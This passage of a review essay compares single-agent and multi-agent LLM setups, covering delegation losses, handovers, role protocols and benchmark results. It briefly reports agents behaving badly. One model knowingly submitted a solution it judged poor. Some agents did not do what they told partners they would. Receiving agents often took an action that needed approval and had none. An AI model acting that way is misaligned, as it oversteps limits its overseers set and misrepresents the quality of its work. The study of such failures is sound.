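The study's best-known figures are probably those for error amplification, 17.2 for independent agents and 4.4 for centralised teams. The 17.2 is an estimate of how much extra work coordination failures create, based on the tokens in the records of each run. It doesn't mean that independent agents failed 17 times as often as a single agent, which would be impossible because the single agent failed on more than half of the tasks. The study also gives a simpler measure, the team's failure rate divided by the single agent's, which was only about 1.1 to 1.3. For example, independent agents failed on 63.0% of tasks and single agents on 53.4%, a ratio of 1.18.

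The ordering is still informative because a lead agent that checks results can catch mistakes that independent agents let through. But error amplification had no clear effect on performance once the regression included the other measures of coordination.

#### Predicting the best arrangement

The regression explains about 37% of the variation in results not used to fit it (R² = 0.373). A much simpler formula, using only the model's general ability, the number of tools and the number of agents, explains 36%, so the detailed measures of coordination add little. The regression is better at ranking arrangements. It identified the best one for 87% of the held-out configurations, compared with 20% for a random choice and 54% for a choice based on the model's ability alone.

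These held-out cases came from the same six benchmarks, and the regression was much less reliable at predicting success rates on a benchmark that wasn't used to fit it. It also requires the single agent's score as an input, so anyone using it has to try the task, or many tasks like it, with one agent first.

The study is good evidence that the arrangement has to fit the task, but it doesn't show whether agents would choose the right arrangement themselves, because it imposed each one. In the Minecraft tasks, the lead agent had to use a team even where one agent could have finished in three turns. The main experiments used at most four agents, and a single agent took only about seven turns on average. The software results rest on 20 problems per configuration, so each has an uncertainty of about 20 percentage points either way.

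### Comparisons at equal budgets

Anthropic's results on research questions left open how much of a team's advantage comes from using more tokens. *PACE* (Sajjadi Mohammadabadi, 2026) proposes that a gain can be attributed to teamwork only if the single agent used at least as many resources as the team. A single agent doing as well with no more resources than the team is enough to rule out a gain.

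In a study by Choi and colleagues, which Sajjadi Mohammadabadi reanalyses, a debate among five agents scored lower than a simple vote among their initial answers (71.5% against 74.7%), even though the debate used more computation. A single attempt by one model averaged 67.0%, so comparing the debate only with a single attempt would wrongly credit the gain to discussion.

Debates cost more than the number of agents suggests, because the agents read each other's answers. A debate among K agents over T rounds uses as many tokens as

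KT + (T − 1)K(K − 1)r

separate attempts, where r is the share of an attempt's tokens that the model writes itself. With five agents, two rounds and r = 0.5, this comes to 20 attempts. A fair rival to that debate is therefore a vote among 20 answers.

Across nine published studies, Sajjadi Mohammadabadi found 123 comparisons in which a team beat a single attempt and that also included a result from repeated attempts. In 53 of them, the team did not beat the repeated attempts. Most of this evidence concerns agents that all answer the same question, so it is more about the number of agents than about dividing work.

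Tran and Kiela (2026) tested division in *Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems on Multi-Hop Reasoning*, using questions that require several facts in sequence. They gave each arrangement the same total number of thinking tokens, the units of text a model writes while reasoning before it answers. One design split the question into ordered steps, and another split it into parallel subtasks. With 500 thinking tokens, the single agent averaged 39.0%, the ordered steps 37.6% and the parallel subtasks 34.2%. At every budget above the smallest (100 tokens), the single agent was the best or statistically tied with the best.

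They also offer a theoretical reason. Let Y be the correct answer, C everything a single agent can see, and M the messages that agents in a team write from C. Then

I(Y; C) ≥ I(Y; M),

where I is mutual information, a measure of how much one thing tells you about another. The messages can lose information about the answer but can't add any. An ideal single agent could always write the same messages itself and answer from them, so it never has to do worse than the team.

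A real model may overlook or confuse things in a long context. It then works in effect from a damaged version of C, and the inequality no longer guarantees that this version gives it more information than good messages would. Tran and Kiela accept this, and predict that teams can catch up when a single agent uses its context badly. The argument also assumes that C is fixed, but subagents that search the web or run programs bring in information that the single agent may never have had. The theory therefore fits short, self-contained questions better than a programming task that takes a week.

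#### Commercial scaffolds and simple ones

METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, made a comparison closer to real programming work. It measures a model's time horizon, which is roughly how long a person would need for tasks that the model completes half the time. Readers had suggested that METR was underestimating what models could do in commercial products because it tested them in plain scaffolds. METR's *Measuring time horizon using Claude Code and Codex* (2026) therefore tested two models in both kinds of scaffold, with the same token budget for each model.

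METR tested Claude Opus 4.5 in Claude Code, where it could start subagents, and in ReAct, a simple single-agent loop. It then resampled the results repeatedly to see how often each scaffold came out ahead. Claude Code came out ahead in 50.7% of the samples, effectively a tie. GPT-5 did better in Codex than in Triframe, METR's own scaffold, in only 14.5% of samples, but this difference was not statistically significant either.

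Only the first comparison tests optional subagents against a single agent. In the second, the "simple" scaffold, Triframe, uses more agents than Codex. Before every action, Triframe has one subagent advise, several propose actions and several more rate the proposals, while Codex at the time was a single loop. If anything, that result slightly favours a fixed division of work over none.

Claude Code's time horizon barely changed when METR gave it four times as many tokens in a second run. But METR adapted both products it tested to run automatically, and people normally check the work as it goes. An agent that chooses its own subtasks can still treat them as fixed. In one run, Opus 4.5 made a four-step plan, realised at the fourth step that its solution was poor, and submitted it anyway.

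### Small repairs and long projects

The case for using subagents gets stronger as software jobs get longer. In tests by Li and colleagues on SWE-bench Verified, where each job is one repair, switching on subagents cut Claude Code's success rate from 83% to 59% and Kimi Code's from 77% to 59%, while Codex stayed at 71%. LoopsBench tasks require long sequences of connected development work, often tens of thousands of lines of code. With subagents, Claude Code solved 6 of the 28 tasks, up from 2, Codex solved 7, up from 6, and Kimi Code stayed at 7.

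Overall, the versions with subagents used 1.4 to 3.3 times as many tokens. By the rule above, the losses on small repairs are real because single agents did better with fewer tokens, though teams may have lost some tasks by hitting the time limit. The gains on long projects are harder to interpret because single agents never had the chance to use the extra tokens.

Lyu and colleagues found that, on randomly chosen tasks, teams passed about 1 to 5 percentage points more of the hidden tests than single agents did, at 2.6 to 3.8 times the cost. Two runs of the same set-up on the same ProgramBench task differed by about 7 points, so a single agent could easily beat a team on any one task. *Scaling Inference-Time Compute with Teams of Coding Agents* (2026) similarly found that teams did better than single agents but cost 3 to 7 times as much. A strong lead agent with cheap helpers that only gathered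 information for planning got nearly half of the full team's gain for 14% of the extra cost.

Lyu and colleagues found that single agents matched or beat teams when both had spent the same amount. After $3 on ProgramBench, the average single agent passed 68% of the tests and the average team passed none. This comparison is slightly unfair to the teams, which were still building at that point. Comparisons at higher budgets are unfair to single agents, which had usually declared the job finished and stopped by then.

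Much of the difference between single agents and teams on hard tasks came from single agents stopping too early. On one task, rebuilding a database tool called atlas, a single agent running GPT-5.6 Sol stopped with 47% of the hidden tests passing, while a team reached 77%. When the researchers told the single agent to try out the original program thoroughly before writing anything, it reached 75%. Across the hard tasks, this instruction raised the average score by 6.7 points and cost 50% more, while subagents raised it by 8.8 points and cost 275% more. The median gain was 1.3 points from the instruction and 4.9 from subagents, so a few large improvements account for much of the instruction's average gain.

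It is too early to conclude that better models make teams of agents unnecessary for hard software, because the evidence is mixed. Across 16 hard tasks, the average gain from subagents fell from 8.8 points with GPT-5.6 Sol to 2.8 with GPT-6.1 Sol. On atlas, a single GPT-6.1 Sol agent passed 88%, and subagents added only 2 points. But in the study's random sample, which contained ten hard tasks, the median gain rose from 2.0 points with GPT-5.6 Sol to 8.4 with GPT-6.1 Sol.

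The researchers also ran three hard tasks for much longer, up to 20 hours for a single agent, and told the agents to continue whenever they stopped. At equal cost, the team did clearly better on one task, slightly better on another and worse on the third. People had more say in how the work was divided here, because the main agent had instructions to use subagents aggressively and give each its own module and files.

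Some of the benefit in these long runs came from starting afresh. Lyu and colleagues cleared a single agent's context every three hours, and in all six comparisons it improved faster over the first hour than an agent that kept its old session. In one comparison, the agent in the old session had only one unfinished item in its notes, syntax highlighting, and spent the whole hour on it. Six hours later, its program passed no more tests than before. A new team starting from the same code did no better than the restarted single agent for the same money.

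Restarting didn't close the whole gap with the older model. On the task where the team did best, that model's single agent wrote all 7,728 lines in one file, while the team spread its code over 22 files. Dividing the work may have helped because it forced the agents to split the program into parts.

Agents seem to use teams even for tasks that don't need them. In the ordinary runs, Codex's main agent had instructions to delegate independent parts "when useful" and could decide the rest itself. It delegated in every run, on easy and hard tasks alike, typically to between seven and ten subagents.

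## What is lost when one agent hands work to another

A lead agent that delegates a subtask has to describe it to an agent that has seen none of the lead agent's work. This takes time, and information can be lost at any point between the lead agent's brief and the final merge.

### A handover, step by step

Suppose the lead agent in the payment job has talked with the shop's owner, read the order code and learned that the shop accepts returns for 60 days. It then hands the refund work to another agent.

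First, the lead agent writes a brief. Besides the usual objective, sources and answer format, the *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026) recommends that the brief state the criteria for success and when to stop and report uncertainty. A brief could cover all of this and still leave out the 60 days if the lead agent didn't realise that refunds might depend on them.

Lead agents sometimes omit even details that the subagent plainly needs. In *AppSci-Bench* (2026), a lead agent interviews a simulated client and has subagents build an AI application. In 29 of 292 builds, the lead agent had learned the name of the data field for attached files but left it out of every brief, and the finished application failed to read attachments properly. Claude Opus 5 and Kimi K3 never made this mistake, while the weakest model made it in 8 of its 18 builds that involved attachments.

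The subagent then fills the gaps in its brief with guesses, and the lead agent may already have made guesses of its own. Stojanovska, Kirsten and colleagues (2026), in *Lost in Delegation*, asked teams for the release year of *The Night We Met*, a 2026 book by Abby Jimenez. The lead agent, running GPT-5, told its subagent to look up the song of that name by Lord Huron. The subagent followed its brief and correctly gave the song's release year, 2015, so the team got the question wrong.

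When the subagent reports back, the lead agent usually sees the answer but not the failed attempts behind it. In the same experiments, single agents got about 73% of items right when web pages refused access, compared with 52% to 54% for teams. A single agent can see that a site has blocked it and look elsewhere, but a lead agent that isn't told about the block may send the next subagent to the same site. Telling subagents to report such failures helped only a little.

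Finally, someone has to combine the agents' work. Suppose the checkout agent's code records the payment company as a number, but the refund agent's code expects a name. The two changes are in different files, so Git merges them without reporting a conflict, and refunds fail.

### Cognition's argument against multi-agent systems

Walden Yan, a co-founder of Cognition, bases a widely read argument on losses like these. In *Don't Build Multi-Agents*, Yan (2025) imagines a lead agent that has to build a copy of Flappy Bird, a game in which the player steers a bird between green pipes. The lead agent asks one subagent for a moving background with pipes and another for a bird that the player can move up and down. The first misunderstands and builds a background that looks like Super Mario Bros. The second builds a bird that doesn't look like part of a game and moves nothing like the original. The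 lead agent then has to combine two parts that don't match.

Yan doubts that copying the user's original request into both briefs is enough in real use, because the request has usually developed over a long conversation and the lead agent has read files before deciding how to split the work. Any detail from that history could change what a subtask means. His first principle is therefore to share context, including full records of what agents did and not just individual messages.

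Even if both subagents know everything the lead agent knows, they may draw the bird and the background in different visual styles, because neither can see what the other is doing. Nobody specified a style, so each subagent chose one by starting to draw. Yan's second principle is that actions carry implicit decisions, and conflicting decisions give bad results. In ordinary code, such decisions include what to call a field or what to do when a customer leaves a form blank.

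The second principle is harder to satisfy than the first, because even a lead agent that shares everything it knows can't tell one subagent what another will decide ten minutes later.

Yan thought developers should by default rule out any design that breaks either principle. The simplest design that follows both is a single agent with one continuous context. For jobs too long for the context window, he suggested adding a model that compresses the history into key details, events and decisions. Cognition had trained a small model for this, but Yan warned that such compression is hard to get right and that a long enough job will still reach the limit.

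He also considered letting agents resolve disagreements by talking to each other, as engineers do, but judged that the agents of 2025 could not do this reliably. In an interview on jxnl.co, *Why Cognition does not use multi-agent systems* (2025), he added that good collaborators keep track of what the other person knows and needs to hear.

The essay contains no measurements, and Yan concedes that the Flappy Bird example may seem contrived. Cognition also had a commercial interest in the conclusion, since it sells Devin, which it had built as a single agent.

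### Why reading divides more easily than writing

Anthropic described its multi-agent research system the day after Yan's essay appeared. A few days later, LangChain, a company that sells a framework for building agents, argued that the two posts conflict less than their titles suggest. Yan wrote mainly about agents that write code, whereas Anthropic's subagents mostly read, and a single agent writes the final report.

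If two subagents return contradictory findings, the lead agent can compare and check them. Two pieces of code have to work together, but a contradiction between them may stay hidden until someone runs the program. Reading also leaves the files unchanged, so the lead agent can discard a bad report and lose only the work spent on the search. A bad edit is harder to discard because other agents may already have built on it.

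Developers of coding agents have often had subagents gather information rather than make changes. According to Yan, Claude Code in June 2025 usually gave subagents questions to answer rather than code to write, and it never worked in parallel with them. *Building Effective AI Coding Agents for the Terminal* (2026) describes an agent whose subagents at first had all the main agent's tools, which led to conflicts when both tried to update the to-do list at once. In the later design, the subagents that explore the code can only read, and only the main agent manages the list.

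But teams lose information on reading tasks too. Stojanovska and colleagues tested four models from 2025 on lists of separate facts, such as the release years of five books, which should be ideal for dividing. On facts from before the models' training data ended, single agents and teams that had to delegate both scored 77%. On newer facts, single agents scored 75%, teams that had to delegate scored 66%, and teams whose lead agent could choose whether to delegate scored 64%.

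A likely reason is that when a lead agent knows a book, it can add helpful details to the brief, such as the author, but when the book is unfamiliar, its additions are often wrong. The comparison somewhat disadvantages teams because their lead agents had no search tool. Results also varied by model, and the smallest, Qwen3-30B, did better in six of eight comparisons when it had to delegate.

Dividing only the reading also limits how much time a team can save. In one run that Li and colleagues examined, Kimi Code had to rebuild a program that highlights log files. It had 17 subagents study the program's behaviour in parallel but assigned none of them to write the new version.

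### One writer, several contributors

In *Multi-Agents*, published ten months after his first essay, Yan (2026) partly changed his mind. He still thinks swarms of agents writing in parallel see little real use. He accepts that agents have built a browser and a compiler this way, but points out that such projects have a simple test of success, which most software lacks. Cognition now finds it useful to have one agent make all the changes while others contribute advice or criticism.

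#### A reviewer with a clean context

Cognition has a second agent, Devin Review, check the changes that Devin writes. It finds an average of two bugs per change, and Yan classes roughly 58% of them as severe, such as logic errors and security holes. He reports that the review works best when the reviewer starts without any of the writer's context. This keeps the reviewer's context short, which helps, and makes it work out what the code does from the code itself, so it may question things the writer took for granted, including a bad instruction from the user.

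This seems to conflict with the earlier advice to share everything. Agents that write seem to need the shared history, while agents that check can do better without it. The writer's fuller context is useful again when Devin decides which of the reviewer's findings to act on. Without that filter, the two agents could get stuck in a loop or undo something the user had asked for.

Yan doesn't report how many false alarms the reviewer raises, or how many bugs a reviewer with the full history would find. *Cross-Context Review* (2026) gives some independent support for reviewing without that history. A model reviewing work in a fresh session did better than the same model reviewing it twice in the session that had produced it.

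The benefit depends on which model wrote the code, though. In *Cross-Model LLM Code Review* (2026), review by the same model helped GPT-5.5 but not Claude Opus 4.7, possibly because Claude had already caught most of its errors while writing. A reviewer's approval is also weak evidence that code is correct. The AI reviewers in *More Effort or a Different Model?* (2026) wrongly accepted far more changes than they wrongly rejected.

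#### Weak models that don't ask for help

Cognition also tried having a fast, cheap model do the work and call a stronger one when it got stuck. This is difficult because the weaker model has to detect when a problem is beyond its ability. Yan suggests requiring at least one call per task, or always requiring one for certain jobs such as merge conflicts. He also found it better to send the stronger model the weaker one's whole context with a broad question, such as what to do next, because the weaker model may not identify the narrow question that matters.

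The stronger model has to communicate well too. If the weaker model never opened an important file, the stronger model should tell it to read the file and ask again, but by default the stronger model often makes up a theory instead.

Cognition's own SWE-1.5 was too weak for this arrangement, even with Claude Sonnet 4.5 advising it. Pairing Claude and GPT models worked better. The choice then depended more on which model was best at a particular subtask, such as debugging or writing tests, than on when to ask for help. Yan gives no figures for either pairing.

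#### Managers that tell too much and hear too little

Devin can now also act as a manager that splits a large task among other Devins. This is self-directed decomposition, and it stretches the one-writer rule, since the agents under the manager presumably each write code. Yan lists three faults that Cognition had to work on:

- Managers gave instructions that were too detailed, which backfired when they didn't know the code well.
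- They assumed that the other agents could see what they saw.
- Subagents did not, by default, send back discoveries for the manager to pass on to the rest of the team.

The last fault would be serious in the payment job. The refund agent would find the 60-day problem and handle it in its own code without telling the checkout agent that it had to record which company took each payment. Yan attributes this to models not having been trained in settings where such messages mattered.

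By 2026 Cognition was selling both the reviewer and the manager as parts of Devin, so its advice has matched its product both times. The advice may still be right, but the figures on Devin Review come from the company that sells it.

### When people make the division

Yan's argument could count against using several agents, against letting agents choose the subtasks, or only against poor communication. One way to tell these apart is to have people divide the work and see whether the losses remain.

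*CooperBench* (Khatua, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) tested pairs of agents by asking each agent to build one of two features for the same existing software. The features were compatible but usually touched the same code. With GPT-5 or Claude Sonnet 4.5, pairs succeeded on about 25% of tasks, roughly half the rate of one agent building both features.

*Decentralized Multi-Agent Coordination and Communication in Shared Codebases* (Mediratta, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar test with more arrangements and a newer model, Claude Opus 4.8. Each task pairs two requests, written as if by developers who don't know about each other. Some pairs call for clashing edits to the same code, though a single solution can satisfy both. Others need a shared interface, so the two pieces of code must agree on how they exchange data. The table gives the share of tasks in which the combined code satisfied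 both requests.

| Arrangement | Clashing edits | Shared interface |
|---|---|---|
| One agent with both requests | 62% | 86% |
| Lead agent that briefs one subagent per request | 58% | 77% |
| Two agents, one after the other | 54% | 77% |
| Two agents at once, able to exchange messages and told each other's request | 56% | 83% |
| Two agents at once, able to exchange messages | 20% | 63% |
| Two agents at once, unaware of each other | 16% | 57% |

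The working agents didn't choose the split in any of these arrangements, so Yan's argument doesn't count specifically against letting them choose it. Two agents working in turn did nearly as well as one on the clashing edits, so the argument doesn't count against using several agents as such either. The large losses came when agents changed related code at the same time without knowing each other's task.

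This evidence is limited because both research teams deliberately chose pairs of tasks that interact, and a sensible engineer might well have given both tasks in a pair to the same person. The results show that a division made by people can lose just as much, but not whether people or agents would divide a given job better.

#### How far better communication helps

Poor communication explains much of the loss, but giving agents a way to send messages isn't enough to prevent it. Mediratta and colleagues found that the agents mostly discussed the right things, but left about a third of the messages unread and read less than a quarter before starting to edit. In *CooperBench*, the software put each message straight into the other agent's next prompt. This reduced merge conflicts but did not raise the success rate, because agents didn't do what they had said they would or were wrong about what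 their partner was doing.

Telling each agent the other's request helped far more. In 85% of the conversations about the clashing edits, the agents then agreed on which of them would own the disputed code. Runs with an owner succeeded 61% of the time, compared with 29% for the rest. This suggests a weaker form of the one-writer rule, with one writer for each disputed piece of code instead of one for the whole project.

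However, these runs cost 2.7 times as much as a single agent on the clashing edits, and in 15% of conversations one agent ended up doing both jobs while the other withdrew.

One advantage of having people divide the work beforehand is that they can write down what each handover must contain, test it, and reuse it. The lead agents in *AppSci-Bench* wrote each brief from scratch and sometimes forgot the attachment field. A planned change would give subagents the specification as a file, which should remove that error.

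In his 2025 interview, Yan also described early planning as a way to avoid explaining the context repeatedly. But no plan or file written in advance would have included the refund rule.

### What a larger context window can fix

Claude Opus 4.8 had a context window of a million tokens in these tests, yet two agents unaware of each other scored only 16% on clashing edits. The missing information would have fit in the window, but it was in the other agent's context or depended on a decision that agent had not yet made.

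Window size matters more when a job outlasts one agent's context, or when it passes through a chain of agents that each write a summary for the next. In *Agents Cannot Hand Over What They Have Not Yet Understood*, Liu (2026) compared a single agent with such a chain on 56 small text games whose rules the player has to discover. The single agent played eight rounds of a game and remembered everything. In the chain, eight agents played one round each and left a note of at most 300 characters for the next. With four of the six models tested, the chain finished about where the single agent had been after four rounds. With the other two, the chain did worse than that.

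Liu separated the causes by comparing four average scores, each out of 5:

- M is the score of the single agent with its full memory.
- F is the score of new agents that receive the complete record of earlier rounds.
- C is the score of new agents that receive a short note whose writer could read the complete record.
- R is the score of new agents that receive a short note whose writer saw only the previous note and one round.

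The total loss is then

M − R = (M − F) + (F − C) + (C − R).

The terms on the right are the cost of changing agents, of summarising once, and of summarising summaries. For GPT-6.1 Sol, on the ten games where it lost most, the scores were M = 4.24, F = 4.29, C = 3.47 and R = 1.65. This gives

2.59 = −0.05 + 0.82 + 1.82.

Changing agents caused no loss, and about 70% of the loss came from summarising summaries. Asking for more careful notes made little difference. Liu thinks this is because some rules become clear only after several rounds, and an agent that hasn't yet understood a rule doesn't know which observations to write down. The games are artificial, and Liu does not expect losses of the same size in software work. But a lead agent in the payment job could leave out the 60-day return period for the same reason.

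A larger context window should reduce this kind of loss, because agents can pass on the full record for longer before they have to summarise. *Handoff Debt* (KC and Budathoki, 2026) tested handoffs on real code by interrupting repairs and having another agent take over. Compared with giving the new agent only the files, adding the full record cut the median number of steps by 57% to 59%, and adding notes cut it by 20% to 46%. The full record made the first prompt about nine times as long as notes did, but total token use still fell by half or more because the new agent had less to rediscover. Success rates rose less consistently, by 1 to 15 percentage points.

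Giving an agent more history can also do harm. Mediratta and colleagues had two agents work in turn. When each agent was shown the earlier edits, the share of handovers in which one overwrote the other's work rose from 15% to 30%. Agents often treated those edits as failed attempts at their own task. They could see what the other agent had changed, but not the request it was working on.

Passing on a fact doesn't help if its importance gets lost. Sun, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *When "Must" Becomes "Maybe"*, studied office tasks in which an action, such as sending a document, had to wait for approval. The summaries and plans they produced often mentioned the missing approval but presented it as a formality. The researchers chose kinds of handover likely to cause this, so their rates don't measure how often it happens in ordinary work.

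In one comparison, the receiving agent chose the forbidden action in 81% of cases. Describing the missing approval only reduced this to 73%, but explicitly labelling the action as one that must stop reduced it to zero. So in the payment job, a note that the old refund code "may still be useful" is much weaker than an instruction not to delete it until the last 60-day return period has ended.

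## How much structure self-organising agents need

People who give a job to a team of agents can assign each agent a role, put one agent in charge, set the order in which the agents work, or only set rules for claiming tasks and merging changes. Several research groups have varied these choices while keeping the model and the number of agents the same, which is necessary for a fair test of who should divide the work.

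### Four ways to hand out roles

In *Drop the Hierarchy and Roles*, Dochkina (2026) ran more than 20,000 tasks with eight models and teams of 4 to 256 agents. The main comparison is between four protocols that differ in who picks the roles and what an agent can see when it starts work.

| Protocol | Who picks the roles | What an agent sees first | Quality in the pilot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coordinator | One agent, for the whole team | The role the coordinator gave it | 0.640 |
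| Sequential | Each agent, in an order set by people | The finished work of every agent before it | 0.724 |
| Broadcast | Each agent, after a round of announcements | What the others intend to do | 0.510 |
| Shared | Each agent, all at the same time | The roles agents took in earlier tasks | 0.503 |

In the sequential protocol, an agent may also skip a task if it decides it has nothing to add. If agents did the payment job this way, the refund agent would read the checkout code before starting. It could then notice that the code didn't record which company took each payment, but the checkout agent would already have finished.

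The pilot used eight agents running GPT-4.1-mini, a small model from 2025. Another language model rated the results from 1 to 4 on accuracy, completeness, coherence and readiness for use. Dochkina divided the total by 16, so scores run from 0.25 to 1. The sequential protocol scored 44% higher than the fully autonomous one.

A later test compared the two best protocols using 16 agents running Claude Sonnet 4.6. The fixed order with self-chosen roles scored 0.875 out of 1, and the coordinator scored 0.767. Two other models, DeepSeek v3.2 and GLM-5, each scored about 12% higher with the fixed order. Dochkina concludes that agents do best with a little structure, and that people should give them a mission and a protocol but not assign their roles.

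#### Free roles or better information

Agents in the winning protocol choose their own roles and see what their predecessors have finished, while the coordinator's agents are assigned roles, all work at once, and see none of each other's work. The study can't separate the effects of these two differences because it has no group of agents with assigned roles that worked in the same order and saw the same finished work as those in the winning protocol.

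Dochkina's other results suggest that seeing finished work matters more than choosing roles. Agents in the broadcast and shared protocols also chose their own roles, but without seeing any finished work, and they scored well below the coordinator's team. Dochkina's explanation is also mostly about the information agents have. Intentions can change, roles from earlier tasks may not suit the present one, and a coordinator's plan is limited by one agent's judgement.

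Agents that wait to see each other's finished work can't work in parallel. Sixteen agents in sequence need 16 model calls one after another, whereas the coordinator's team needs one call for the plan and then one round of simultaneous calls. Dochkina suggests having small batches of agents take turns, but hasn't yet reported a test of this. A chain of agents that each extend the last one's work also closely resembles a single agent revising its own draft. The smallest team had four agents, so we can't tell from the study whether a single agent would have done as well.

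The tasks are another reason for caution, because they are synthetic and the harder ones call for written plans, such as one for moving a company to a new security system. No tests can show whether such a plan works. Dochkina acknowledges that the model judging the answers may prefer long ones, and a chain of agents that keep adding to earlier work could well produce longer answers.

The 0.875 to 0.767 comparison is also weak evidence on whether people or agents should divide the work, because the coordinator is itself an agent and so both protocols are self-directed.

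### Tests on working code

Programming tasks allow a firmer check because researchers can run the code. In *Language Model Teams as Distributed Systems*, Mieczkowski, Collins and colleagues (2026) gave teams of up to five agents sets of 20 programming subtasks. Each agent received its subtasks beforehand in one experiment, while in the other the agents claimed subtasks themselves and exchanged messages as they worked.

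Teams with assigned subtasks typically worked 1.36 times as fast as a single agent, while teams that claimed their own worked at 0.88 times its speed. The teams that claimed their own subtasks also failed a median of 19 tests during the work, compared with 4 for the assigned teams. Agents wrote to the same file simultaneously, replaced files that a teammate had finished, or started a subtask before the one it depended on.

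Claiming subtasks did help when one agent was slow, because the others could pick up unfinished work. The slowest agent in each round typically finished 1.4 seconds after the average when agents claimed subtasks, compared with 2.6 seconds when they didn't.

These tasks suited advance assignment unusually well. The researchers had written all 20 subtasks and knew which depended on which, so nothing like the refund rule could turn up halfway. The agents in the second experiment chose who did each subtask but did not define the subtasks themselves.

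In a second study, *Improving the Efficiency of Language Agent Teams with Adaptive Task Graphs*, an overlapping group of researchers (Mieczkowski, Ku and colleagues, 2026) let agents discover subtasks as they worked. Their system, LATTE, uses a shared diagram in which each node is a subtask and each arrow means that one subtask must wait for another. Workers can add subtasks and claim free ones, but only the lead agent can take work away from a stalled agent or order an extra check. In the payment job, the refund agent could add the missing database field as a subtask and make its own work wait for it, and the lead agent would see the change.

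The researchers compared LATTE with four other arrangements, all with five agents, on analysing data, fixing bugs and extending a software library. The token figures cover successful runs only.

| Arrangement | Accuracy | Tokens per run |
|---|---|---|
| Task diagram that agents can change (LATTE) | 79.7% | 148,000 |
| Equal agents with no lead | 73.9% | 419,000 |
| Lead agent that assigns the work | 70.1% | 379,000 |
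| Task diagram fixed after planning | 57.6% | 297,000 |
| Fixed roles (MetaGPT) | 33.9% | 397,000 |

The cleanest comparison is between the two task diagrams. In both, a lead agent made the first plan, but in one, no agent could change it afterwards. On the bug-fixing task, agents reached 100% accuracy with the changeable plan and 44% with the fixed one. On the library task, where the agents knew every required function from the start, both plans led to 40%. These results fit the argument from unpredictability and are some of the best evidence for letting agents revise a division of work after they have begun.

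The evidence that teams do worse without a lead is weaker. LATTE's advantage over equal agents could be chance (p = 0.16), though the equal agents used nearly three times as many tokens and overwrote each other's work about 35 times per run, versus 4 under LATTE. MetaGPT's poor result comes from only one set of fixed roles, which includes a product manager and an architect that a bug-fixing job hardly needs, so other fixed roles might do much better.

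### Do weaker models need more structure?

Dochkina argues that only strong models benefit from organising themselves, and that agents below some threshold of ability do better with fixed roles. The direct evidence comes from comparing two models in teams of eight. With Sonnet 4.6, agents that chose freely scored 0.594 and those in fixed roles scored 0.574. With GLM-5, agents that chose freely scored 0.519 and those in fixed roles again scored 0.574.

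Those gaps are about 0.3 and 0.9 points on the 16-point scale, and Dochkina gives no significance test for either. Two models are too few to locate a threshold. GLM-5, supposedly below it, still gained 12% when its agents chose their own roles in a fixed order, and GPT-4.1-mini did better that way than under a coordinator. If there is a threshold, it seems to apply to agents that choose freely with little information about each other, not to self-chosen roles in general.

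Dochkina's explanation is that strong models can judge their own competence. Sonnet 4.6 sat out 8.6% of the time and GLM-5 only 0.8%. But Dochkina also reports that models below the threshold sit out too often, which is hard to reconcile with GLM-5's low rate.

A broader test gives the idea more support. In *An Empirical Study of Coordination Mode as the First-Class Citizen*, Ren, Bai and colleagues (2026) had teams of agents build ten web applications from the requirements of university course projects. An automatic grader tried out each application, scored it from 0 to 100 and sent the team its findings. Each team had three rounds. The researchers tried ten ways of organising the agents, including "swarming", in which agents claim tasks freely. The table gives average scores after the third round for four of these methods.

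| Arrangement | DeepSeek v4 Flash | DeepSeek v4 Pro | GLM-5.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Swarming | 62.9 | 83.0 | 86.4 |
| Pipeline (architect, back end, front end, tester) | 71.3 | 83.7 | 87.6 |
| Oversight by a project manager | 75.2 | 78.3 | 85.3 |
| Quality checks planned first | 80.6 | 85.5 | 80.7 |

With Flash, the weakest of the three models, swarming came last of the ten arrangements, almost 18 points behind the best. It was less than 4 points behind the best with Pro and about 1 point behind with GLM-5.2. But the gap was larger with two more expensive models, which built one of the applications, a messaging service. GPT-5.5 scored 87 with swarming and 96 with its best arrangement, and Claude Opus 4.8 scored 85 and 97. A stronger model may make free choice less risky without making it the best option.

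Ren and colleagues conclude that pipelines give the highest quality and that heavy management hurts. Their averages only partly support this. The pipeline came first with only one of the three models, and the project manager's team came third of ten with Flash. They also ran most combinations only once, so small differences between arrangements are weak evidence.

How people divide roles can matter more than whether they assign any. On an application for tracking a company's equipment, teams whose agents each took a whole feature averaged 82.4, compared with 57.2 for teams whose agents each took a technical layer, such as the database or the web pages. An action such as approving a user has to change stored data, check permissions and update a page. When it fails, an agent that owns the feature can repair all of it, but if each agent owns one layer, no agent is responsible for the whole action.

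### Prompts and model generations

The model mattered more than the imposed structure in a test described in Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026). Teams of 10 to 80 agents had 12 hours to build a text-based fantasy game that people could play on the web. Each agent had its own virtual machine, and each team had a forum and a code repository. Anthropic used three prompts:

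- a baseline that told agents to form teams and work together;
- a version that also listed which teams to form, such as core programming, art direction and play-testing;
- a version that made one agent chief executive and told the rest to take assignments from it.

The prompts made little difference, and every version of the game was bad. The games ran too fast or too slowly for people, had baffling interfaces and were very hard to learn. How the agents worked together did change with the model, and Anthropic measured this in two ways.

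The merge rate is the share of pull requests, or proposed changes, that had gone into the common version by the end. Code sharing measures how far an agent works in files that others also write. For each file, it takes the proportion written by other agents. It then averages these proportions, giving more weight to files in which the agent wrote a larger share. Suppose an agent wrote 90% of one file and 10% of another. Its code sharing is

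0.9 × 0.1 + 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.18,

so it mostly keeps to itself. An agent that wrote half of each file would score 0.5.

Agents running Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 worked in the same files but merged few of their changes. Teams of 80 opened 876 and 980 pull requests respectively, many of which conflicted, and abandoned most of them. Opus 4.8 and Mythos Preview agents merged most of their changes, but largely because each agent stayed in its own files. Only Sonnet 5 agents had both a high merge rate and a fair amount of shared code.

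The newer agents in effect structured their own work by giving each file one owner, though no prompt had asked them to. This may be sensible, since agents do badly when they edit the same code without knowing each other's tasks. But someone still has to make the files work together, and the games suggest that nobody did this well.

The finding about prompts is weaker than it looks. If every game is bad, the results are unlikely to show that one way of organising the team is better than another. Anthropic also averaged both measures over the three prompts, so its published figures can't show whether, for example, teams with a chief executive merged more. And a prompt only asks agents to follow a structure, whereas in LATTE and in Ren and colleagues' tests the scaffold enforced much of it.

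### Choosing where to look

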